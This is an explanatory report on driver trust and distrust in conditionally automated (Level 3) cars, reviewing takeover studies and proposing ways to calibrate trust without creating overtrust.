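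Shi and Bengler had predicted that Tetris would allow the fastest takeovers because, as in driving, people must track moving shapes and respond to them. The result fits their prediction, but takeovers may have been fastest with Tetris simply because participants played it on a tablet and did both other tasks on a laptop, which could take longer to put away. The experiment also had no group that only watched the road, so it does not show how much faster Petra would have been.

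These times are longer than those in most other studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Part of the gap arises because Shi and Bengler measured until the driver pressed a button to switch the system off, while others measure until the first movement of the wheel or brake. Participants also had no reason to hurry, since the car ahead had only sped away. Earlier meta-analyses found that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. The test-track figures therefore show how long people take when nothing seems urgent, and many could probably have been faster.

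### Why a quick takeover can still be a bad one

One participant in the test-track experiment, a 27-year-old student, was typing the summary in the dark and the rain when the take-over request came. The student put the laptop away, took the wheel and switched the system off in 6.21 seconds, faster than the average for that task. But the student then could not reach the accelerator because the seat was still pushed back. A stationary balloon car was in the lane ahead. The student steered around it with the left hand while pulling the seat forward with the right, and never looked in a side mirror.

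This was an extreme case, but 13 of the 28 participants with usable video did something similar at least once. They moved the seat or switched off the interior light after they had taken over, or they changed lanes around the balloon car without looking at the next lane. Another participant would have hit the balloon car if the hidden driver had not stepped in. The recorded times do not show these problems. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that time alone does not measure how safe a takeover is, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect its quality.

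The danger is clearest when the driver has to change lanes. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), French researchers had drivers read a scrolling text in a simulated Level 3 car at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved left and revealed a stationary car eight seconds away. Two cars were approaching in the left lane at 120 km/h, and the first disappeared into the blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. Drivers therefore had five seconds after the text stopped to see it in the mirror.

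Fifty of the 113 drivers crashed, mostly into that first fast car. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and pulled out after both cars had passed. The successful drivers could also reconstruct the traffic better afterwards, although they may have remembered the two cars because they had waited for them. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who know more about their surroundings get their hands back on the wheel sooner but do not reliably take over better.

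Researchers who assign the non-driving-related task (NDRT) may also underestimate how absorbed trusting drivers become. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 32 drivers in a simulator at Tsinghua University did a single assigned task in some trials and chose and switched tasks in others. In the 20 seconds before the request to take over, the typical driver looked at the traffic once when the task was assigned and not at all when drivers could choose. When they could choose, drivers' median trust was higher (78 against 71 out of 100) and they felt less ready to take over (52 against 62).

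Petra would probably handle a takeover request better than any of these drivers because her hands are empty, her seat is in position and she has seen the traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. But if Petra watches only the road ahead, she would miss a car coming from behind, like the one that caused most of the crashes in the French experiment.

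A driver who watches the road without steering keeps much of what she would know from driving, but loses the feel of the car. Kinnear and colleagues describe a 2015 simulator study in which Louw, Merat and Jamson compared people driving by hand with people who took their hands off the wheel but kept watching. When a stationary vehicle blocked the lane, the watchers started to avoid it later and then steered more sharply.

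### Whether distrust makes drivers faster

The best-known evidence in favour of distrust is Payre's 2016 simulator experiment, in which 69 drivers had either a simple or an elaborate practice session with a fully automated car. In an emergency, drivers who trusted the car more were slower to retake manual control, but only if they had done the simple practice.

The result from the simple-practice group favours distrust in one respect, because a new user who doubts the car seems to react sooner when something goes wrong. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres during each second of delay. The result also fits the trust-manipulation experiment described earlier, in which the group encouraged to trust the car took over more than a second later.

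The correlation between low trust and faster reactions does not show that low trust made anyone faster. Cautious people may both doubt the car and react sooner. Reaction time is also only part of a takeover. A driver who grabs the wheel after half a second may do worse than one who checks the mirror first. The car in Payre's study was fully automated, so its drivers had less reason to expect an emergency than Level 3 drivers, who know that the car may prompt them to take over.

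The elaborate-practice group's results are more encouraging for carmakers because they suggest that drivers could trust the car without being slow. But each group had only about 35 drivers, so trust may have slowed the well-practised ones a little without the experiment detecting it. A significant result in one group and a null result in the other also don't prove that the two groups differed.

The Guangzhou experiment complicates the case for distrust. Its drivers made 21 takeovers each, and those who trusted the car more took longer but scored better on takeover quality, which meant gentle braking, little acceleration along the road and little drift across the lane. (One sentence in the article's discussion contradicts the link with time, but the results and conclusion both report it.) Both links were weak, with path coefficients of .137 for time and .083 for quality. A smooth takeover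 is usually a good sign, but a driver who brakes hard for an accident may be doing the right thing. Drivers also filled in the trust questionnaire after each takeover. They were told to rate their trust as it had been beforehand, but a takeover that had just gone well could have raised their answers.

### Interrupting a car that is doing the right thing

A driver who distrusts the car may step in when it is coping, a drawback that reaction times can't measure. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens in a real car. Thirty-six people aged 30 to 75 first spent about two hours on public roads in Virginia in a car that appeared to drive itself but was steered by an experimenter in the back seat. On a test track, the car then followed another vehicle at 72 km/h until a cardboard box appeared in the lane 78 metres ahead. The car braked to a stop in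 front of the box for some participants and swerved around it for others. Both manoeuvres were correct, at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²), well below Regulation 157's threshold for an emergency manoeuvre.

Video was available for 34 participants. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, but only two took control, one during the braking and one during the swerve. Both pressed the brake rather than the cancel button. The driver who interrupted the braking steered around the box into the next lane and then stopped. The driver who interrupted the swerve braked when the car was already moving into the next lane, and stopped there. Britten and colleagues judged both interventions safe.

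Two of the 34 drivers (6%) took control, but with so few people the true share could be from under 1% to about 20%. Both had been looking towards the road when the manoeuvre began, as had 20 others who did not step in. None of the 12 who were looking away took control. If looking made no difference, both drivers who took control would still have come from the watching group about 41% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that watching the road makes people more likely to step in, though that is plausible.

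Britten and colleagues concluded that most participants trusted the car after a couple of hours. However, they did not measure trust, and inferred it from people doing nothing. Participants had other reasons to do nothing. They knew the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls and could take over in an emergency, so they may have trusted the experimenter more than the car. They had also just heard that the track laps would show them which manoeuvres the system could perform.

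Drivers intervene more often when manoeuvres are harsher. Britten and colleagues cite a simulator study by Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring in which drivers intervened in 15.7% to 25.5% of critical braking manoeuvres, and some of these interventions ended in collisions. Drivers with less trust were more likely to intervene, a direct link that the Virginia experiment did not show. In a simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of the drivers intervened when the car carried out a minimum risk manoeuvre. Because both studies used simulators, these shares may not hold on real roads.

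#### How an interruption turns a safe manoeuvre into a dangerous one

The figures from the Virginia track show the risk of cancelling the system's braking and then hesitating. A car at 72 km/h that brakes at 0.3 g needs about 68 metres to stop, which leaves it 10 metres from the box. Suppose the driver cancels the braking after two seconds by turning the wheel. The car is still doing about 51 km/h and is 44 metres from the box. If it rolls on for one second before the driver brakes, the driver must brake at 0.34 g to stop just at the box. If it rolls on for two seconds, the driver must brake at 0.65 g, more than twice as hard as the system was braking.

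A driver who interrupts a swerve takes over between lanes and has to finish or reverse a lane change they did not start. In two other simulator studies that Britten and colleagues cite, Roche and colleagues required drivers to take over in the middle of critical manoeuvres. During lane changes, drivers tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit the obstacle. During braking, they tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. Because the takeovers were mandatory, the results show what can happen when drivers interrupt a manoeuvre, but not how often they would choose to.

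The driver in Virginia could steer around the box because the next lane was empty. In the French simulator, the same decision would have put the car in front of faster traffic. Regulation 157 lets the system resist a driver's input when a collision is imminent, but that cannot help when the manoeuvre is going well and the driver's steering creates the danger a few seconds later.

### Taking the wheel with an old picture of the road

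Most distrusting drivers do not watch the road all the time. In Manchon and colleagues' simulator, they spent half the drive on other tasks. A typical distrusting driver therefore looks up, is startled by something, and has to judge it without having seen what led up to it. This driver is more ready than a trusting one to take the wheel, but may know little more about the traffic.

Drivers who take over without a request also lose the time that a request gives them, some of which they could use to check their mirrors. At 130 km/h, a driver who looks up from a phone and takes the wheel two seconds later has travelled only 72 metres. The gaze check in Regulation 157 offers little protection, because a driver can pass it by glancing at a lorry ahead.

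The first seconds of manual driving are the least stable, even when the driver has had ample warning. On the first day of the Nottingham commuting study, drivers strayed up to two metres from the centre of the lane and were often outside the lane markings. They strayed furthest about three seconds after a planned takeover. By the fifth day the deviation had fallen to between 0.5 and 0.8 metres. Drivers took over best on the fourth day, when fog forced an unplanned takeover. Kinnear and colleagues report the explanation that people do not drive as well as they can when they see no need to. Startled drivers may concentrate harder because they see the need, but they have less time to prepare.

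Unrequested takeovers are not necessarily rare, since drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator made about five an hour even in sunny weather. Most are probably harmless. The danger is that a driver swerves or brakes hard after glancing at only one part of the scene, and no study here has counted how often that happens on real motorways.

### How long a driver can keep watching

Petra has an advantage over the film-watcher only while she is alert. Shi and Bengler's review of earlier experiments found that people who do nothing during Level 3 driving become more tired and may even fall asleep, while a stimulating NDRT slows the onset of fatigue. The film doesn't guarantee an advantage either, because a monotonous NDRT makes people more tired than a stimulating one. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), long periods of automated driving can themselves cause fatigue, which may then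 make takeovers worse.

Requiring drivers to watch the road does not seem to be enough to keep them watching, since the Level 2 drivers in the field studies described earlier drifted into other activities. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings, although two of the studies it cites found that workload fell when the system was on. In that case, drivers must still monitor the road but have less of the work that kept them alert.

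Distrust may keep a driver alert for longer than a duty to watch the road does. People who doubt the car have a reason to look, whereas the sleepy participants in the fatigue experiments had mostly been given nothing to do and showed no sign of worry. Low-trust drivers in one of the gaze studies described earlier also had wider pupils, which suggests effort rather than drowsiness. But effort is hard to keep up, and little happens in most hours of motorway driving. Nobody has yet followed distrusting Level 3 drivers over months of commuting, so we don't know whether they would grow tired, start to trust the automation or stop using it.

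The availability check does little to detect drivers who are tired from watching the road, because a driver who stares ahead and thinks of nothing still blinks and moves their head.

### When watching pays

Watching prevents a crash when the car fails without a request and the driver catches the failure. It causes one when the driver spoils a manoeuvre that would have worked. A rough balance, per million kilometres, is:

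*crashes prevented by watching = (unannounced failures × share the driver rescues) − (correct manoeuvres × share the driver interrupts × chance that an interruption causes a crash)*

Suppose that the car makes 200 correct evasive manoeuvres per million km, that a driver who is watching interrupts 6% of them, as in Virginia, and that one interruption in 100 ends in a crash. Watching then causes 0.12 crashes per million km. If the driver would prevent half of the crashes that unannounced failures would otherwise cause, watching prevents more crashes than it causes only when the car would have more than 0.24 such failures per million km. For a driver who interrupts 20% of manoeuvres, near the middle of Becker and colleagues' range, the threshold is 0.8 failures per million km.

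All of these inputs except the two interruption rates are invented, and the formula leaves out that drivers who watch the road probably take over better when the car asks them to. It still shows why the same habit can be protective in one car and harmful in another, and that a driver who watches without interrupting gets the benefit with only fatigue and lost free time as drawbacks.

The table applies this to four drivers. "Reliable" means that the car handles what it meets or asks for help in time.

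| Driver | System | Main hazard | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, absorbed in an NDRT | Reliable | Takes over in time but unprepared, with the seat back or a mirror unchecked | The laptop user on the test track, and the 50 crashes in the French simulator |
| Trusting, absorbed in an NDRT | Unreliable | Does not see a failure that the car has not noticed | The slower recovery of trusting drivers in Payre's simple-practice group |
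| Distrusting, watching or half-watching | Reliable | Interrupts a correct manoeuvre, or takes the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane | Interventions in the studies by Britten and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues |
| Distrusting, watching or half-watching | Unreliable | Is too tired to catch the failure, or catches it and overreacts | The fatigue findings that Shi and Bengler review, and the overreactions in Roche and colleagues' simulator |

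## How to help distrusting drivers without creating overtrust

A driver who distrusts a reliable car loses free time and may interrupt manoeuvres that were going well. But persuading that driver to trust a car that turns out to be unreliable creates another hazard. Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave one group of drivers an introduction that promoted trust, and six of them hit an obstacle that everyone in the other group avoided. The aim is therefore trust that matches what the system can do.

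A trust rating alone can't show whether a driver trusts the automation too little or too much. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, assessing trust calibration directly means comparing people's trust with independent evidence of how well the system performs.

Designers of a measure should also say whether it is meant to change drivers' trust, willingness to delegate, use of the system or understanding of its limits. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats these as distinct. A course on how fog limits the system may lead drivers to use it less, which is a success if they had been overrating it.

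### Matching the measure to the reason

Drivers refuse for different reasons, so no single measure will suit them all. The table proposes a match.

| Reason for refusing | Measure to try | Sign that it has helped | How it could create overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not understand the system | Explain its limits and its takeover requests | The driver can predict when the car will request a takeover | The driver feels informed but predicts no better |
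| Has never used it | Tutoring and graded practice | The driver uses it where it works and leaves it off elsewhere | Practice covers only easy roads |
| Feels uncomfortable | A gentler driving style, or a display of what the car detects | Fewer unrequested takeovers | A smooth ride hides poor detection |
| Dislikes having to drop an NDRT in a hurry | An NDRT that pauses itself | Quicker and calmer takeovers | The driver becomes more absorbed |
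| Has correct doubts about the car | Improve the car | The car's failure rate falls | The carmaker persuades the driver instead |
| Prefers to drive, or has no use for the free time | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Explanations before, during and after an event

#### Before the drive

Researchers at Ulm University tested whether advance information protects trust when a car malfunctions. In a Level 3 driving simulator, 47 people played a game on a tablet while the car overtook other traffic. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned part way through, gave a warning, slowed and stopped at the roadside. Some of these drivers already knew that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and had experienced one such stop during practice. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode. All 47 rated their trust from 1 to 7.

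| Average trust | Just before the malfunction | Just after | At the next rating | At the end of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 drivers without the information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| 12 drivers with the information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Only the uninformed drivers showed a significant dip. Trust before the main drive was almost the same with the information (5.19) as without it (5.33). This is encouraging for carmakers that hesitate to mention a system's weaknesses.

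The benefit was small, however, and the uninformed drivers recovered by the next rating. The researchers did not test whether the two dips differed, and with groups of 11 and 12 drivers, a gap of 0.4 points could be chance. The informed drivers had also practised the stop, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. The researchers recorded only ratings, so it is unknown whether informed drivers would use the system more.

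#### After a takeover request

Repeated takeover requests may also reduce trust. In an earlier experiment by the Ulm group, 31 people regained trust after one request but not after another at the end of the drive. Explaining each request afterwards might seem a natural remedy.

In a Munich simulator experiment, 40 drivers each went through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Half were told the reason for each takeover request. These drivers felt more strongly that they understood the system, but they did not accept it any more than the others did. Their trust fell after a takeover at roadworks, while the trust of drivers without explanations did not change after any of the three takeovers.

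If a driver learns that the car can't handle roadworks, lower trust there would be better calibrated, as long as it did not spread to open motorway. The experiment did not test this.

#### During the drive

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested spoken explanations from a small dashboard robot. Everything the robot said was accurate for 15 of the 30 drivers, while for the other 15, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong. Each driver did one drive in which the robot said what was happening and why, then another in which it said only what was happening unless the driver asked for more.

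Drivers with the unreliable robot took 2.45 seconds on average to take over after the spoken request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. Taylor and colleagues think the slower group was checking the road for confirmation. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Yet the two groups' ratings on Jian's trust scale did not differ significantly, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

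Drivers could also ignore a request. They obeyed the unreliable robot about as often as the reliable one when the robot gave its reasons unprompted, but significantly less often when it gave only the short message. Taylor and colleagues concluded that full explanations stopped drivers from noticing that the robot was unreliable, and suggested giving less information when the system is uncertain.

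That conclusion rests on nine refusals in 240 requests. In the only simple pattern that fits the published statistics, three drivers of the unreliable robot and two of the reliable one each refused once with full explanations. With short messages, four drivers of the unreliable robot each refused once and no driver of the reliable one did. Refusals of the unreliable robot therefore hardly changed. The difference between four drivers out of 15 and none is not significant (exact test, *p* about .10). The short messages also always came in the second drive, when drivers had more practice.

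Obeying a takeover request is not a clear sign of overtrust either, because Level 3 drivers are required to respond. The robot was wrong about details of the event, and a careful driver might take over because they doubted it. The finding about refusals is therefore less useful than the finding that inaccurate explanations can increase takeover times.

#### Feeling informed and being informed

An explanation can make people feel better about a system without adding to what they know. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler et al., 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information during a takeover request with a version that had none, in an online study of 225 people. The extra information raised participants' ratings, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation.

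Manchon and colleagues saw something similar when they gave some of their 61 drivers false warnings through a strip of coloured lights around the cockpit. Drivers' ratings of how well they understood the car fell by 16 to 25 points out of 100 after these warnings, but their trust did not. In interviews afterwards, drivers often said they had understood the lights even when there had been nothing to understand. For example, they assumed that the car had seen something they had missed, and this reasoning would lead them to excuse a faulty system.

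*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes a simulated-driving study of wrong explanations with 232 people, stresses that explanations must be accurate and suit the person and situation. A practical check could be to show drivers ten short clips after the explanation and ask them to predict in which ones the car will request a takeover, rather than ask whether they understood. If they do no better than drivers who heard no explanation, the explanation has reassured them without helping them predict takeover requests.

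### Tutoring and graded practice

New users usually learn more from a few trips than from a brochure. In a Swedish simulator experiment with 34 people, those who had used Level 2 systems trusted a Level 3 car more when it asked them to watch the road with it, and they also drove more safely. People who choose Level 2 cars may already have been more trusting and more skilled, so the experience may not have caused the difference.

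The timing of a fault during practice seems to affect trust. Manchon and colleagues had their simulated car lose the lane markings and zigzag for 350 metres, either one minute into a 35-minute drive or near the end. Among drivers whose warning lights worked properly, those who experienced the fault early rated their trust about 7.7 points out of 100 lower throughout. Trust rose by about a third of a point per minute on average, so this gap equalled roughly 23 minutes of ordinary gains. The researchers did not find this effect among drivers with faulty lights, and Ebinger and colleagues found no significant difference between early and late swerves, so the effect of an early fault is uncertain.

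Starting with easy situations also has risks. Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Trust in what?* that situations such as passing an oncoming car on a straight road reveal little about what a car can do, so drivers may trust it too much. In the simulator experiment that compared trusting and distrusting drivers, people whose first manoeuvre was the milder of two gained trust, then lost that gain at the harsher one.

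A sensible course would therefore start gently and become more demanding. The steps below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them together.

1. With the car parked, the tutor explains where the system works, what a takeover request looks and sounds like, and what happens if nobody responds.
2. The driver uses the system for about 20 minutes in steady traffic, watching the road as much as they like.
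3. The tutor triggers planned takeover requests, first with the driver's hands empty and then with a phone or book in them. The driver practises checking the mirrors before steering.
4. In a simulator or on a closed track, the driver experiences a real limit of the system, such as missing lane markings, and a minimum risk manoeuvre.
5. The driver predicts what the car will do in several situations, and the tutor corrects the mistakes.

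Interviews after Manchon and colleagues' drive show why the fourth step is useful. Most drivers had not understood why the car zigzagged and were surprised to learn that it needed lane markings. Payre's experiment suggested that practice can also reduce the delay that trust seems to cause in emergencies, so it may help trusting drivers as well as doubtful ones. Someone has to judge whether a driver is ready. To help develop guidelines for testing drivers, researchers have taken eight professional driving assessors on the road with simulated Level 3 automation.

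### Driving style and feedback for uncomfortable drivers

Some drivers understand the car but dislike how it drives. In a test-track study by Ekman and colleagues, 18 people rode in a car that they believed was driving itself, while a hidden driver used a defensive or an aggressive style. In the defensive style, the car braked more gently (0.10 to 0.13 g, compared with 0.17 to 0.32 g) and kept more distance from other road users. Participants gave the defensive style a median trust score of 6 out of 7 and the aggressive style a 5, with significant differences in three of seven traffic situations.

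A gentler driving style does not always help. Some participants found the defensive car sluggish, and neither style reassured people when the car overtook with an obstructed view. They objected to the decision to overtake, which smoother steering could not fix. A car that waits until its view is clear would probably reassure them more.

An automated car's driving style seems to matter to distrusting drivers too. Chen and colleagues showed 204 drivers videos of a careful and an aggressive automated car, and estimated trust on a seven-point scale among those who drove carefully themselves.

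| | Careful car | Aggressive car |
|---|---|---|
| High initial trust | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Low initial trust | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Drivers with low initial trust rated the careful car higher than the most trusting drivers rated the aggressive one. But the gap between the two groups stayed at about 1.1 points even when the car drove carefully. The ratings come from online videos without any accidents, so they show what people like to watch, and the differences may not be the same size on the road.

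Driving style can also mislead people about a car's ability. The same person drove both versions of the car in Ekman and colleagues' study, so trust changed even though the driver's ability did not. A carmaker could use the same effect to make a car with poor sensors feel safe. Gentle braking is worth having for comfort, but it should increase trust only if the car also detects hazards well.

Uncomfortable drivers may also want to see what the car has noticed. In *Improving Passenger Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles Through User-Adaptive HMIs*, Hartwich, Hollander and colleagues (2021) gave 50 first-time users the same simulated ride three times, with a different display each time. One had only a speedometer. Another always showed the traffic the car had detected and its next manoeuvre. The third showed this information only around nine complex situations, about a quarter of the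 ride.

Both displays reduced discomfort during the ride by similar amounts. Afterwards, people with higher initial trust rated the ride as safest, clearest and most comfortable with the event-only display, while people with lower trust showed only a tendency to prefer the permanent one. People generally rated the event-only display as the better product, especially those with higher initial trust.

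These participants sat in the passenger seat of a Level 4 car, with no NDRT and no need to take over. In a Level 3 car, a permanent display could keep a distrusting driver watching the car instead of a film, so the driver would feel better but gain no free time. A reasonable design would start with the permanent display and let the driver switch to event-only information at any time. If drivers switched after a few weeks, that would be a useful sign of growing trust.

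### NDRTs that pause automatically

A driver who trusts the car may still avoid films and games because stopping them in time is a nuisance. The requirement in UN Regulation 157 that films stop does not cover a driver's phone or tablet.

*Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles* (2016) proposes showing the takeover request on the tablet, phone or laptop in use. A connected device could go further by pausing the film or game, saving its place and showing which way to look. The driver could then respond at once without losing their place, and would not be tempted to finish a level or a sentence first.

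The evidence for this idea is indirect. A pause frees the driver's eyes but not the hands. Some drivers might rely on the device to interrupt them and become more absorbed, which would leave them worse off if the car failed without requesting a takeover. An experiment should therefore compare automatic with manual pausing, both when the car requests a takeover and when it fails without a request. It should record mirror checks as well as takeover times.

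### What a priming experiment implies for information campaigns

Campaigns reach drivers before they have used the car. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) studied how long first impressions last. They showed 42 students videos of a simulated Level 3 car in three sessions. Each session began with ten videos. For half the students, the car coped in all ten, and for the other half, it failed in all ten. In the next twenty videos, the car coped 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session.

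Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would like to take over. After seeing the outcome, they could change their answer, and then they rated their trust in the situation from 1 to 7.

Stated trust adjusted quickly. In the 70% session, students who had watched ten failures rated their trust at 1.6 on average, and this rose to 3.3 one video later. The average for those who had watched ten successes dropped from 5.5 to 4.3. Over the 20 videos, ratings followed the car's accuracy and did not differ significantly between the two halves of the sample.

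The takeover answers showed the opposite pattern, differing with the priming but not significantly with the car's accuracy. Students who had seen only successes agreed with the car more often, and students who had seen only failures were more likely to change their answers after watching what it did.

There are reasons to be cautious about this contrast. The rating questions asked about the situation the students had just watched, so the ratings were bound to follow the latest video. The agreement score counted a match if a student left the car in control and it coped, or wanted to take over and it failed. A student who never took over would have scored 95%, 80% and 70% in the three sessions. The score therefore mixes reliance on the car with skill at spotting trouble, and the failures all took place in bad weather, which gave students a clue about when to take over. The students weren't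 driving, so the behaviour measure was also based on their answers to a question.

If the contrast holds on real roads, a survey is a poor way to judge a campaign. Drivers may describe the car's limits sensibly after seeing an advertisement full of perfect trips and still rely on it too much, or tell an interviewer that the car is fine after seeing a week of crash reports and still leave the system off. A campaign should show both successes and limits, including how often and in what conditions the car requests a takeover. Its sponsors should judge it by how drivers activate the system, monitor it and take over from it some weeks later.

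### An acceptance test for any measure

A measure that builds trust in a reliable car may build just as much trust in an unreliable one. Researchers can check this by testing the measure on two versions of the same simulated car, one reliable and one that looks identical but sometimes drifts out of its lane or brakes late without requesting a takeover.

Researchers should recruit people who seldom or never hand over control and randomly assign them to one of the two cars, with or without the measure. Once the drivers have taken enough trips to encounter the faults, the researchers should count how many switch the system on. The figures below are invented.

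| | Use of the reliable car | Use of the unreliable car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 40% | 40% | Drivers do not tell the cars apart |
| Measure A | 70% | 41% | Passes |
| Measure B | 70% | 68% | Creates overtrust |
| Measure C | 42% | 15% | Protects drivers from a bad car, but does not help them use a good one |

Measures A and B would look equally successful in a study that used only the reliable car. Most of the experiments in this section didn't include an unreliable car, so their measures could work like B.

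#### How many drivers the test needs

A study large enough to show that a measure helps distrusting drivers can be far too small to show that the measure is safe. A study needs about 42 drivers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 40% to 70%. At that size, the margin of error on the change is about 21 percentage points either way, so a study that found use of the unreliable car unchanged at 40% could have missed a substantial rise. Narrowing the margin to ten points takes about 185 drivers per group.

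#### When use rises a little on the unreliable car

Many measures will fall between A and B. Whether they reduce crashes overall depends on how dangerous the unreliable car is and how common such cars are. Suppose manual driving leads to 1.0 crashes per million km, the reliable car to 0.5 and the unreliable car to 5.0. A measure that raises use by 30 points on the reliable car prevents 0.15 crashes per million km of driving where automation is available (0.30 × 0.5). If it also raises use by 10 points on the unreliable car, it causes 0.40 crashes per million km on that car (0.10 × 4.0). The measure then reduces crashes overall only if at least 73% of the cars are reliable. For measure B, the threshold is about 88%.

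Researchers should record how long drivers watch the road, because a driver who closely monitors an unreliable car is in less danger than one who is using a laptop.

### Common failures in testing measures

Several mistakes make a measure look better than it is:

- Researchers measure only trust ratings, which missed the slower takeovers in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.
- They test one session, although a measure that works on the first day may be unnecessary, or no longer safe, by the fifth.
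- They recruit students or enthusiasts. The Ulm participants averaged 27 years of age and rated their trust at 4.9 out of 7 before they had touched the car. They can't show what would persuade a 60-year-old who has refused the system for a year.
- They change several things at once, so nobody knows which part of the package to put in the car.
- They count every rise in use as a success, even in fog or on roads where the system performs badly.

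### The objection to nudging people who have good reason to refuse

A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others. In a Level 3 car, it could be a cheerful voice that keeps offering to drive, or a screen that makes "yes" easier to press than "no". The objection is that some drivers are right to refuse, and nudging them exposes them and the people around them to a risk they had avoided. The carmaker also gains from the sale, while the driver may bear the blame for a crash. Without a public crash rate for Level 3 cars, a company can't simply assert that its doubters are mistaken.

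Leaving distrusting drivers alone can also harm them. If the car really is safer, a driver who keeps control because of a false belief runs a risk they would not choose if they knew the facts. This is a good argument for informing drivers but not for pushing them to use the automation, because accurate information helps drivers whether or not their doubts are justified. UN Regulation 157 already rules out the strongest nudge, turning the system on by default, by requiring the driver to activate it deliberately after each start.

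A fair rule would be to use only methods that would still work if drivers knew how and why the carmaker was using them. This rule would allow an honest account of when the car requests takeovers but exclude a voice tuned to sound more confident than the system's performance justifies. An independent body should run the acceptance test, since a carmaker has little reason to look for overtrust in its own customers.

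The car should also let drivers refuse. Drivers who say they enjoy driving, or get carsick when they read, should be able to turn the prompts off permanently. Those who refuse because they expect to be blamed for a crash need a clear promise about who will pay, which a tutorial can't replace.
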